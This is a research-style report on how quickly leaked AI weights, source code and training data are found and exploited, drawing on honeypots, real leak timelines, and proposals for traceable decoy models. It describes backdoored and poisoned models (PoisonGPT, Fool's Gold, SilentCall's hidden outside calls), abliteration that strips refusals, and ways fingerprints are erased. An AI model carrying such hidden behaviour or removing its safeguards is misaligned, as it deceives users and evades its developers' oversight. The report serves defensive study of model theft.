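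Symantec's total can't be converted into a daily rate without a start date. It also doesn't show how many attackers there were, as TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* points out. The honeypot received the agent's instructions from one address and the mining script from another a day later. The same operators may have sent both, but a count of addresses would record two visitors.

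Pillar reports 35,000 sessions at an average of 972 a day, which implies about 36 days of observation. Cohen and Fogel give 40 days in their fuller report, which would make the average 875. They attribute the sessions to three coordinated actors but don't define a session. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect AI models to tools and databases. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between that campaign and the marketplace, so the 35,000 sessions don't measure the size of the resale operation.

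They also argue that the steady high volume shows systematic targeting rather than opportunistic scanning. Volume alone can't show that, because a single scheduled program can produce any number of sessions. GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, logged more than 91,000 sessions on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that just two addresses probed AI services tens of thousands of times.

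Small counts can be more informative when researchers examine the contents of the requests. InferD received 601 requests carrying a program that would have searched a server for passwords and cloud keys. The requests came from three addresses in two countries, and all three used the same unusual software label. A more capable version of the program was first seen three days after the original. Hammouchi and Lenzini infer that the tool was under active development, but they don't claim that one operator sent all the requests, since unrelated people could have used the same tool.

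The published reports give approximate times for discovery and validation on a few decoys, but they do not give the time from exposure to the first real attempt at use. The totals above do not measure how long any of these steps took.

### Scanners and leaked weights

The honeypots show people looking for free computing power, which a stolen weights file doesn't provide. Someone who breaks into model servers to save money may therefore have little interest in weights, especially when many capable models are free to download.

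Visitors to Ollure asked the decoys 501 times to download versions of public models altered to stop refusing requests. Evidently these visitors cared more about the hardware than about the models already on it. Visitors to InferD mostly asked for models small enough to run on consumer hardware, though Hammouchi and Lenzini caution that an Ollama decoy attracts tools built to look for such models. A decoy that claimed to hold an unreleased frontier model might attract different people.

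Ollama's upload function offers a more direct test, because it can send a model's weights from the server to another site. Ollure received 24 upload requests from 12 addresses, but none named an actual model, so nobody used this function to try to take the weights of a model on the list. Fourteen requests contained an outside web address and the other ten a file path, which suggests that the senders were testing for security flaws. Anyone can legally download the models on the list, so visitors had no reason to steal them, and the result doesn't show whether they would try to steal a private one.

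Researchers also can't use the hours between a decoy server's exposure and a test prompt to estimate how soon someone would exploit copied weights, because a thief would send those prompts to his own machine.

The findings about scanning do apply to at least some kinds of file store. On the Raspberry Pi, visitors searched many folders for a type of configuration file that often contains passwords, which didn't require the server to run AI. A web server with weights in an open folder would attract the same scanners, probably just as quickly, because they try addresses across the whole internet. Cloud storage is different because outsiders have to guess or find a bucket's name, as in the experiments by Izhikevich and colleagues.

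A scanner can reach a server without finding the weights on it. The scanners that reached the Raspberry Pi requested a file by its standard name, and a program that requests only that file would miss weights in the next folder. Weights files often have standard names too, which would be easy to add to a scanner's list, but none of these reports describes visitors searching for them. A private model on an open Ollama server would be more visible, because the server includes it in the list of models that visitors request. In 84 days, 979 addresses requested that list from Ollure using Ollama's own command. Visitors could therefore learn a private model's name soon after exposure, even if nobody copied the file for weeks.

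## What real leaks and withdrawn releases show about weights

No decoy described so far has let a visitor take a working private model, so researchers have to reconstruct real cases to learn what happens after one is taken.

A researcher looks for a dated record of each event, from exposure to exploitation, in file histories, forum posts, company statements and news reports. She should enter an interval if a record gives only the latest possible time, and leave the entry blank if she finds no record.

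Five cases have enough public records to try measuring how quickly leaked material is found and exploited, and two involve weights. Meta shared its LLaMA models with approved researchers in 2023, and someone leaked the files. The main accounts are Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* and an interview transcript by Shawn Presser, an AI engineer who posts on GitHub as shawwn. Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 in 2024 and soon withdrew it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

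TrendAI's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes the third case, the leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The other two are usually discussed as leaks of training data. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* gives a timeline of one. The other is a break-in at Mercor, a supplier of training data. Mercor (2026) dates the break-in to late March, and Nolan (2026) reports it in more detail in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

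| Case | Exposure begins | First known access by outsiders | First known use | Missing from these accounts | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights | 3 March 2023 | by 6 March | by 6 March, to generate text | time of the first download; any misuse | Computing, shawwn |
| WizardLM-2 weights | 2024, on release | within a few hours | none reported | exact times; number of copies; any use | 404 Media |
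| Claude Code source code | 31 March 2026 | within hours | none with a date | time of the first download; any attack that needed the code | TrendAI |
| Microsoft storage account | 20 July 2020 | 22 June 2023, by Wiz | none reported | whether anyone else opened the private files | Wiz |
| Mercor's data | late March 2026 | by 2 April | by 2 April, samples on an extortion gang's site | time of the copying; whether it included customers' datasets | Nolan |

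### LLaMA

Meta approved researchers' access to LLaMA case by case, CyberScoop reports. About a week after applications opened, somebody posted a torrent of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so closing a single server doesn't stop the downloads. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

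The public could first get the files on 3 March, the exposure date, but whoever posted them already had a copy and could have given it to someone else days earlier. The torrent accidentally included the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, and Presser thought Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its list. The check might also show when the leaker downloaded the files, but it wouldn't show whether they had privately given anyone a copy.

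Presser started the torrent and saw that it would take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, he found Meta's link, which still worked and delivered 220 megabytes per second. Within about half an hour he was experimenting with the model. The four LLaMA models have 115 billion parameters in total, or roughly 230 gigabytes at two bytes each. Downloading them all takes about 17 minutes at the speed of Meta's link, while taking 16 hours would mean a speed of only 4 megabytes per second. Download time therefore depended mostly on the connection, so it's a poor measure of how badly people wanted the files.

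Presser then announced the link publicly, and Meta closed it within two hours. The torrent was still running, so Meta had closed only one source of the weights. Presser took another 90 minutes to replace the link with a full copy on a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads. His announcement had more than 140,000 views, and he assumes that thousands of people downloaded the models, though he has no count.

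Matthew Di Ferrante, an AI researcher, compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found them identical, according to Computing. Users took longer to get good answers from them. Presser recalls that for the first few days, people on Twitter thought the model was poor. He blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly, and got much better text after changing them. A rival laboratory could probably get useful work from stolen weights sooner, but a thief without Presser's experience or a forum to consult might take longer.

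Public tools appeared in the second week. *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) reports that by 11 March a programmer had run the smallest LLaMA model on a Raspberry Pi, taking ten seconds for each word or piece of a word. On 12 March another programmer released Dalai, a tool for running LLaMA at home. On 13 March a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of the smallest model trained to follow instructions. Producing the training examples cost about $500, and the training itself took three hours on eight rented processors and cost less than $100.

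The Stanford team's modified model appeared within ten days of the leak, but Willison doesn't say whether the team used the leaked files or a copy that Meta had approved. If Meta had approved the copy, the ten days don't measure how quickly leaked weights are exploited. The same doubt applies to the Raspberry Pi example. Either way, the dates give a rough idea of how long skilled people needed in 2023 to adapt a small new model.

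None of these accounts gives a date for any harmful use. Members of 4chan claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines, and forum posts like theirs may be the only evidence of such private use.

### A model withdrawn after a few hours

Microsoft's researchers deleted WizardLM-2 because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reports that several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They must have downloaded it before the deletion, so the first copy was made within "a few hours" of the release, and possibly within minutes.

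Microsoft released this model to the public deliberately, so people didn't have to search for it and had no reason to hide that they had it. The case is good evidence that a company can't take back weights after even a short public release, but it is weak evidence of how long weights would stay unnoticed in a folder that somebody made public by mistake. The decoy buckets of Izhikevich and colleagues, where the first downloads came after weeks or months, are a better guide to that.

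### Claude Code and the use of a leak's publicity

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published a version of Claude Code containing a 59.8-megabyte file, meant to stay internal, that exposed about 512,000 lines of source code. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) reports that security researcher Chaofan Shou spotted it and posted about it on X. Within hours people had copied the code to GitHub, and Zscaler found that some of the copies had more than 82,000 forks. A fork is a user's own copy on GitHub and takes one click to make, so fork counts, like download counts, are a weak guide to how many people use something.

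Anthropic confirmed that it had released some internal source code through a packaging mistake. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the leak didn't include the weights of any Claude model. The code belongs to the software around the model, which connects the model to other programs and sets rules for its behaviour.

That difference limits how much the timing shows about weights. The exposed file was nearly 4,000 times smaller than the LLaMA set. A programmer could read the code on any laptop, and GitHub would host it for free. Presser had to look for a host that wouldn't charge him thousands of dollars when people downloaded his copy of LLaMA.

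The accounts also don't give the time between publication and Shou's post, which would be the time to discovery. Zscaler writes that people downloaded the code from Anthropic's own storage. If Anthropic kept access logs for that storage, it could determine the time of the first download to within a second, and might find that someone discovered the code before Shou did.

By 1 April criminals were offering fake copies of the leaked code on GitHub. Anyone who opened the download installed Vidar, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their traffic through the victim's computer. One fake repository appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code".

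The 24 hours between the leak and this attack measure how fast criminals exploit publicity, because the attack didn't require the leaked code. TrendAI found that the operation had probably been running since February under the names of more than 25 other products, with the same malware behind each name. Its operators switched to Claude Code's name when it was in the news, and they could have done so just as quickly if Anthropic's file had been worthless.

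TrendAI found 104 repositories created within a week of the leak with related keywords, and confirmed malware in two of them.

To separate the two kinds of event, a researcher can ask whether the act would have been possible without the leaked asset. An attacker who studied the leaked code, found an unknown flaw and used it against Claude Code's users would have needed the leak. Zscaler warns of such attacks but gives no date for one. The same test would apply after a leak of a well-known model's weights, when fake model files would probably appear alongside the real ones.

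### Microsoft's 38 terabytes

The 38 terabytes Microsoft exposed included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. People describe the exposure as a training-data leak because it happened while Microsoft's researchers were sharing open AI material, but the private files were not training data. The case is still relevant to weights and training data because a storage link in a public AI project is a likely way for either to leak.

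On 20 July 2020, a link to a Microsoft storage account appeared in a GitHub project so that visitors could download image-recognition models. The link mistakenly gave access to the whole account. It also let visitors delete or replace files, so an attacker could have hidden malicious code in the models that other people downloaded. Wiz found the problem on 22 June 2023, after the link had been public for 1,067 days, and Microsoft disabled it two days later.

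Those 1,067 days are the longest that discovery can have taken, because someone else may have opened the account in the first week without reporting it. Microsoft (2023) admits that its own scanner had already detected the link and that the company wrongly dismissed the finding as a false alarm.

Microsoft concluded that there was "no risk to customers". It didn't say whether outsiders other than Wiz had opened the private files, and it may have had no way to know. According to Wiz, an owner gets detailed records of such links only after turning on logging for that account, which costs extra. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, also keeps summary figures, but by default only for 93 days. If Microsoft had only these figures, it could look back no further than late March 2023, which covers less than 9% of the exposure. The figures would also mix a thief's requests with those of visitors using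 the link as the project page instructed.

Finding no misuse in such records is only weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose there was a 50% chance that somebody had misused the files, with any time in the three years equally likely. If the records cover 9% of that period and would reveal any misuse within it, finding none lowers the chance to about 48%. If the records had a 90% chance of revealing any misuse over the three years, finding none would lower it to 9%.

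So the length of the exposure isn't reassuring in itself. A longer exposure gives more people time to find the files, and if the owner couldn't detect access, three years without any sign of it is hardly better evidence that nobody found them than three weeks would be.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In late March 2026 a hacking group planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting programs to AI services. Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. By 2 April Lapsus$, an extortion gang, had claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data and had posted samples. If the claim is genuine, attackers copied the data and began exploiting it within about two weeks of its exposure.

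The samples appeared to include workplace messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. They don't show that the gang took any customer's training dataset, and Nolan describes reports that it did as unconfirmed. Meta had suspended its work with Mercor by 4 April, while OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). teiss reports that Mercor has since said the breach exposed client information, which could mean anything from contact details to whole datasets.

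More is on record about the people who worked for Mercor. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter on a Massachusetts government site, Mercor tells its experts that the incident affected their personal information. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), contractors had filed at least seven class actions by 23 April, which Mercor disputes, over material such as interview recordings and face scans. If the stolen data had contained no personal details, there might have been no letter or lawsuits, and researchers would have had fewer dates to work with.

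The one reported use of information from the breach involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners because it considered the model's hacking abilities dangerous. Members of a private chat group gained access to it on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor.

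So the group reused leaked information within weeks of the breach. But one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used this person's credentials. Nobody outside the group can tell how much the Mercor information helped. The Next Web attributes the guess to familiarity with how Anthropic formats its web addresses.

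The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks, not cyberattacks. As this report uses the terms, that was exploitation, but it was misuse only in the sense that Anthropic had forbidden it. The group never had the weights. It sent its requests to a system that other people ran, which could have recorded them. Even so, the public learned of the access only when Bloomberg reported it on 21 April.

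### Open releases as a comparison

With so few leaks to study, researchers can look at what people do with weights that companies release on purpose. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues at the research firm 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had removed the safeguards so that the models would comply with requests they had been trained to refuse. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 3,471 original models of this kind and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. Other users had mostly made the copies so that the models would run on ordinary computers.

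The copies are very unevenly spread. One producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of them, an average of more than nine each, while the other originals average 1.9.

Garcia and colleagues argue that deleting an original model hardly affects its availability, because copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. WizardLM-2 fits that pattern. Garcia and colleagues cite an account that published 936 of the compressed copies and later disappeared from Hugging Face. They write that these models persist elsewhere but don't report how many they found.

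They also don't report how long it took from a model's release to its first version without safeguards, which would be the closest public equivalent of the time from a leak to a modified copy. The nearest figures concern Heretic, a program released in late 2025 that reduced the removal of safeguards to one command. Hugging Face had no models made with it in October and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Producers made about 89 originals a month before Heretic and about 338 a month afterwards. The ten days between LLaMA's leak and Alpaca may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly models can be modified now, at least those that such a tool can handle.

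A researcher could calculate the missing lag from Hugging Face's publication dates by counting the days from each model's open release to the first version without safeguards. She would treat models that nobody had modified by March 2026 as censored observations. Some of the lags would be too long because versions deleted before the search are missing.

Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that include, recommend or default to a model without safeguards. They classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous. They had no harmless category, so a tool for processing documents would count as ambiguous at best. The team used an AI model, GPT-5, to sort the programs and didn't check its accuracy against human judgements. The 25% also can't serve as a rate of misuse, because a program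 designed for fraud isn't proof that anyone has used it on a victim.

The number of new programs grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth began before Heretic appeared. Garcia and colleagues link the growth to Ollama, the program that researchers imitated with honeypots, because its catalogue lets developers install a model with one command. This suggests that a leaked file's effect depends partly on whether someone compresses it and puts it where others can easily install it.

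Openly released models can serve as a proxy for leaked ones only with some adjustment. Their developers announce the release date, and users can modify them publicly. Someone who published a modified copy of a leaked model could lose their account or be sued, and the model's owner could demand the copy's removal, as Anthropic did with copies of Claude Code. Public modification of a leaked model would therefore probably be slower, though a famous model could attract enough people to work on it to offset the delay.

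### Leaks that never become cases

LLaMA and WizardLM-2 have timelines because somebody put the weights on a public site, where many people wanted to try them and tell others about it. Size also mattered, because fewer people can run a bigger model and post about it. Willison notes that the smallest LLaMA model shrinks to about 4 gigabytes when compressed, small enough for a hobbyist's computer. In Garcia and colleagues' data, models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of all entries. The AI researcher Stella Biderman told reporters that most people didn't own the hardware needed to run the largest LLaMA model.

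A capable group that stole weights in secret would post nothing, so the theft would never enter a researcher's data. Statisticians call this truncation. It differs from censoring, where the researcher at least knows that the leak exists. Collecting more public leaks makes her estimate for public leaks more precise, but her data would still exclude the secret ones.

Suppose ten sets of weights leak. Three end up on public sites, where people modify them within ten days. Thieves secretly take the other seven and start using them after six months. A researcher who collects every publicly known case finds only the first three and reports that people exploit leaked weights within ten days. If the thieves had started using the other seven the next morning, she would have the same data and reach the same conclusion.

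The visible cases could therefore make exploitation look either faster or slower than it would be after a secret theft. A public leak reaches thousands of people at once, and the recorded time is that of the fastest person, just as a decoy experiment records the time of the fastest scanner. A secret thief is a single group and may be slower, but it may also have its hardware and engineers ready before it takes the file.

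Some secret thefts become known later, when a company discloses them or prosecutors bring charges. Researchers can add these cases to a table like the one above, but it will still omit thefts that nobody detected.

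## Whether decoy weights can be planted and traced

A researcher who can't observe secret thefts could leak a model of her own and see who takes it. Her storage log would record the download even if the thief never posted anything, but it wouldn't show what the thief did afterward. A brief search of the research literature found no published study that has done this. *Let Them Steal* (2026) surveys earlier decoys in machine learning, but those help an owner prove that someone copied a model by querying it, and a thief who has the leaked file doesn't need to query the owner's model.

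### How the experiment would work

Suppose the researcher prepares a model with eight billion parameters (about 16 gigabytes) and gives it a name that suggests an unreleased product. She puts copies in storage folders she controls and makes the folders public at random times. Some folders have names that scanners are likely to guess, and she posts the addresses of others in public code projects. A few serve as controls, with random names that she tells nobody.

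Each copy carries a unique mark that shows which folder it came from. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) hid a 128-bit record of time and place in one layer of a model and still read it without error after light fine-tuning. They didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, so a server could probably give every downloader a different copy.

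The researcher should count only complete downloads in the storage log as retrieval, since a scanner that reads the first few kilobytes to identify a file doesn't get a working model. Storage is cheap enough for a reasonable sample, as 59 copies would fill less than a terabyte. If nobody took any of them, she could conclude that the true rate was probably below 5%. As with keys, though, one scanner might account for every visit.

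After the download, she has to look for public traces. Once a week, she searches model-sharing sites for copies and sends test questions to public AI services to see whether any is running her model. A match gives only an upper limit on the time between download and reuse, as it does with markers in training data.

### What happens after the download

Like any plain weights file, a decoy sends nothing to its owner when somebody runs it on their own machine. Russinovich (2026) writes in *Fool's Gold* that released weights "transmit no telemetry".

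Pickle, a common format for saving models, can include instructions that a computer carries out when it opens the file. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes how to add an instruction that looks up a unique internet address, which alerts the owner that someone has loaded the model. The alert would give the time of validation, which no storage log contains. NVIDIA doesn't report how often such an alert has caught anyone, and it recommends safer formats, such as safetensors, over Pickle. A careful thief can also convert the file or open it on a machine without an internet connection, so the absence of an alert would be very weak evidence that no one had loaded the model.

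A model can also send signals if its user connects it to tools. *SilentCall* (2026) shows that a model can learn to make hidden outside calls while it carries out the user's requests. A researcher who used this in a decoy would be distributing spyware, and some of the people it spied on might have received their copy innocently.

### How to recognise a copy

A model's name is poor evidence of its identity, since Elzer and colleagues saw visitors to their decoy servers create fake models under existing names. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, identifies an exact copy but stops matching once somebody compresses or retrains the model, as users of open models often do. To identify altered copies, the researcher needs a fingerprint, a feature of the model that is still recognisable after such changes.

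One way to fingerprint a model is to train it, before release, to give a particular reply to a secret, odd phrase that nobody else is likely to type. The owner can then test a suspect model by sending the phrase and reading the reply, so the method works on a public service. Another way is to measure how similar the two models' weights or internal calculations are. This requires the suspect model's files, so it can identify a copy that someone has posted for download but not one that runs behind a service.

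In recent tests, fingerprints planted in models usually survived light changes. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on two sets of examples. The fingerprints also survived quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that its secret prompts still worked almost perfectly after quantization.

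Pruning, which removes parts of a model, does more damage. *CTCC* (2025) reports that ProFlingo, a rival fingerprint, held up poorly against it. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one measure of weight similarity almost entirely failed to match a pruned Llama 2 model with its original, and another stayed below 0.58, when a value near 1 indicates a match. Both measures also gave lower values for some fine-tuned models, while the paper's own measure stayed close to 1 for all the fine-tuned models.

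Merging combines the weights of two related models, often by averaging them. Suppose an unmarked model has weights W, and planting the fingerprint changes them by δ. If someone merges the marked model with the unmarked one, and the marked model's share is α, the result is

α(W + δ) + (1 − α)W = W + αδ

If the fingerprinted model's share of a merged model is 30%, only 30% of the change that produced the fingerprint remains. *FPEdit* found that fewer fingerprints survived as the clean model's share grew. The exception was UTF, a method that still worked every time at every ratio tested. *FPEdit* suggests that this is because UTF's prompts use pieces of words that the clean model had barely learned. *EverTracer* (2025) warns that a thief could merge models to erase a fingerprint, and claims that its own method resists this better.

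Nearly all these favourable results come from papers that introduce the method being tested. The tests are also fairly mild. The largest fine-tuning set in *CTCC* has 52,000 examples, and *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) prunes at most half of the weights. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) covers a wide range of merges, with the marked model's share ranging from 10% to 90%. These tests imitate what an ordinary user might do to a model. A thief who suspected a fingerprint could combine several changes, or filter out strange prompts before they reach the model.

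The researcher also has to avoid false alarms. Testing 200 services every week for a year takes 10,400 tests. Suppose each test uses ten secret prompts, and an unrelated model gives the set answer to each prompt 1% of the time. If she requires at least three matches, she should expect about one false alarm a year. Requiring four reduces that to about one every fifty years. Even if a thief's changes gave each prompt a 50% chance of failing, she would still recognise the decoy 83% of the time under the stricter rule. These figures assume that the prompts succeed or fail independently, which is as optimistic here as it was for copyright traps.

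### Two deceptive models on Hugging Face

Mithril Security, which was developing a tool for proving where models come from, did part of this experiment in 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe altering GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Its other answers stayed much the same, and its accuracy on a standard test of toxic language changed by only 0.1%. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the h.

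The false answer could have served as a fingerprint, since anyone could have asked a suspect model about the moon landing. But Huynh and Hardouin don't describe any search for copies. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports more than 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the model, but doesn't give their dates. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, was "pretty sure" that the people who downloaded it knew about the alteration. If he was right, they were responding to Mithril's publicity. Nobody had a reason to steal the model, because the original was free.

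A criminal operation in 2026 appeared to attract far more people. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face project that imitated Privacy Filter, a real open model from OpenAI. Its page had instructions to run a program that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports 667 likes and about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, which would be almost four downloads a second.

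HiddenLayer considers both the download and like counts "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the project had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. This is strong evidence that the likes were fake, but the case that the downloads were inflated rests mainly on their implausible number and their appearance alongside the suspicious likes. Nobody has published an estimate of how many were real. Public download counts are imprecise even without fraud, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) relied on Hugging Face's internal figures, which exclude duplicates. A decoy experiment should likewise use a server's own logs rather than the public counter.

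The criminals may have had a much better record of how soon people ran the download. It contained a program that fetched the next piece of malware from a server they controlled, and the server could log the time of each request from a Windows computer. A plain weights file contains no program, so its use can't be timed this way.

The case doesn't show how quickly people find leaked weights either. The Hacker News (2026) dates the real Privacy Filter to late April, so the imitation appeared within a couple of weeks of a well-publicised release. HiddenLayer found six other projects with nearly the same malicious program, all uploaded on 24 April under the names of other models. As with the fake copies of Claude Code, the operators were apparently using whatever name was in the news.

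### False answers inside the weights

Fool's Gold plants the deception in the model's answers. It targets abliteration, an edit to the weights that stops a model from refusing dangerous requests and takes minutes on a consumer's computer. Russinovich, of Microsoft, trained models to behave normally until someone makes this edit, and then to give convincing but wrong answers to such requests. The training repeatedly simulated the edit and rewarded the model for wrong answers in that state. Separate training goals kept the unedited model's refusals and its answers to harmless questions close to those of the original model.

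Russinovich tested the method on eight models, and seven met his criteria. After the edit, between 51% and 90% of these seven models' answers to dangerous requests contained an error that would make the procedure fail. Models without the defence also make such errors, so the increase of 27 to 84 percentage points is the more useful measure. Another AI model judged the answers. When he adjusted the results using a human expert's verdicts, the increase was only about half as large.

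An attacker can recover some of the correct information. For each of 24 requests, Russinovich sampled 64 answers and combined the most common values. This produced a fully correct procedure for 8.3% of the requests with one defended model and 62.5% with another. Retraining a defended model on another model's unchecked answers cut its share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to about 30%.

Even a version that worked perfectly wouldn't measure how quickly a stolen model is used. It would make the model less useful, but the owner wouldn't learn from wrong answers on a thief's computer that the thief had the model, let alone when he first used it. Russinovich carried out all the attacks himself and released none of the defended models, so he couldn't record how long outsiders took to find or use them.

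One of Russinovich's control experiments could be adapted for measurement. He trained a model to produce a harmless marker text only after abliteration, an edit that removes a model's refusals. The marker appeared in 0.55% of answers to the test prompts before the edit and in 99.98% afterwards. If a researcher put such a marker in a decoy and later got it from a public service, she would have good evidence that somebody had copied and edited the model by that date. She would still miss anyone who kept the edited model private. Russinovich writes that edited versions of nearly every popular open model appear within days of release, so people might soon edit a sought-after decoy too.

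### Worth stealing and harmless to lose

A decoy that could time misuse would have to be convincing and safe at once. The argument that this is impossible has four premises:

1. An experiment can time exploitation only if people who take the decoy go on to use it.
2. They will go on using it only if it offers something they want and can't easily get elsewhere.
3. A model that offers this to people with harmful aims can help them do harm, and nobody can recall it.
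4. A researcher shouldn't give strangers a model that she expects to help them do harm.

The argument is strongest for misuse and doesn't apply to the earlier steps. A finder can't judge a model before copying it, so the decoy only has to look valuable until then. A file of random numbers with the right name, size and format would be enough to time discovery and retrieval, until finders began to warn one another.

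People use free models all the time, so the second premise is too strong as a general claim. Some finders might use a decoy even if it were no more capable than a free model. But the easiest way to make such a decoy is to modify an open model, and a thief can compare weights just as the researcher can. If he recognised the original, he would know that he had stolen something he could have downloaded legally. Training a new model from scratch would avoid this, but it would be much more expensive, and the model would have to be good enough to keep his interest.

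The researcher could try to avoid the third premise by giving the decoy a valuable skill that is hard to misuse, such as reading old handwriting unusually well. This might attract a company that wants to save money, but it wouldn't show how soon someone looking for help with a weapon would use a stolen model.

Giving wrong answers doesn't remove the danger either, because a procedure that fails can still hurt someone. In an audit of 448 answers, Russinovich found that 6.9% of the answers from defended models might have increased the danger, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

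Marks also make a decoy less convincing. *HoneyRoute* (2026), which diverts attackers from a real model to an imitation, describes a conflict between making the imitation's replies realistic and filling them with signals that identify the attacker. A secret prompt that nobody else types avoids most of this conflict, but it reveals nothing until the researcher sends it.

The decoy may also reach people who have done nothing wrong. A thief can post it under a new name without any warning the researcher attached, and it will keep circulating after the study ends. Mithril stated on its page that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but it didn't mention the false answer. Huynh replied to critics that hardly anyone would have used the model unknowingly and that one wrong fact about the moon could do little damage. The second point is more convincing, since he offered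 no evidence of who had downloaded the model. Russinovich would require any released model with his defence to carry a notice that edited versions may produce confident falsehoods. A notice explaining a decoy's purpose would reveal that it was a decoy, so its contents would have to be harmless even to someone who believed it was genuine.

Hugging Face told Vice that "intentionally deceptive content" breaks its rules. Mithril had been in contact with the company but didn't mention the planned upload. Huynh defended the omission, saying the example was educational and had little impact, though he conceded that more coordination would have been useful. A researcher could instead ask the platform's security staff for permission. The staff could also give her accurate download times and remove copies from the site at the end. If they refused, she could host the file on her own storage, where innocent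 users are less likely to come across it.

University researchers may also need approval from a review board, the committee that checks studies involving people. Asking visitors for consent would spoil the experiment, so the board would have to decide whether the deception was justified. Russinovich says he followed the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. He had an author rate the answers and put off outside labelling until he had consulted a board. Because he released no defended model, he didn't have to justify deceiving the public. A board could more easily approve a file of random numbers than a working model, because the researcher couldn't identify or warn the model's later users.

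## What a triggered decoy says about intent

A decoy's log shows when somebody used it and what they tried to do, but not why. Researchers often fill that gap with a short argument:

1. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy.
2. Somebody used this one.
3. So that person is an attacker.

Some researchers use terms that assume malicious intent. Bourke and Grzelak call everyone who tried their keys an attacker, and Mouw calls them "malicious users". Valeros, Rigaki and Garcia (2023), in *Attacker Profiling Through Analysis of Attack Patterns in Geographically Distributed Honeypots*, say that every connection to a honeypot is an attack "by definition".

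The first premise is true by design if it means only that the owner's staff and software never need the decoy. But the conclusion requires the stronger claim that no outsider could have a harmless reason to try it, which is false in a public place. McDaniel (2023), in slides for a security conference, gives the usual premise and then warns that scanners run by AWS, GitHub, GitLab and GitGuardian will trigger any decoy key left in public. He recommends placing decoys in private systems. The argument is stronger there because a visitor must already have access to the system, though the visitor could still be a curious employee.

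### Harmless visitors

*What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?* (Pack, 2024), a diary for the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes leaving one decoy key in the code of a shop's website and another on GitHub. The GitHub key set off so many alerts within minutes that Pack switched them off. Almost all the tests came from one company. Pack names it as GitGuardian (transcribed as "Get Guardian") in a CyberWire interview, *Leaking your AWS API keys, on purpose?* (2024), and says it tested the key several times from similar addresses in Canada. The other tests came from AWS and from a couple of addresses already known for scanning the internet.

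Pack doesn't give totals, but the result depends on whether a researcher counts requests or visitors. Nearly all the requests came from a security company. The visitors were AWS, GitGuardian and perhaps two others, so about half of them were unidentified.

The share of harmless requests may also be higher than it would be after a real leak. Pack named the repository "Canaries" and added a note that invited criminals to try the keys and asked everyone else to ignore them. A thief who read the note would probably have left, while an automatic scanner would have tested the key anyway.

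The key on the shop's website went unused for three days before somebody tested it once with a Python script, through a commercial service that hides its customers' IP addresses. The diary calls this visitor an attacker, but in the interview Pack says it could have been anyone from a criminal to a security researcher.

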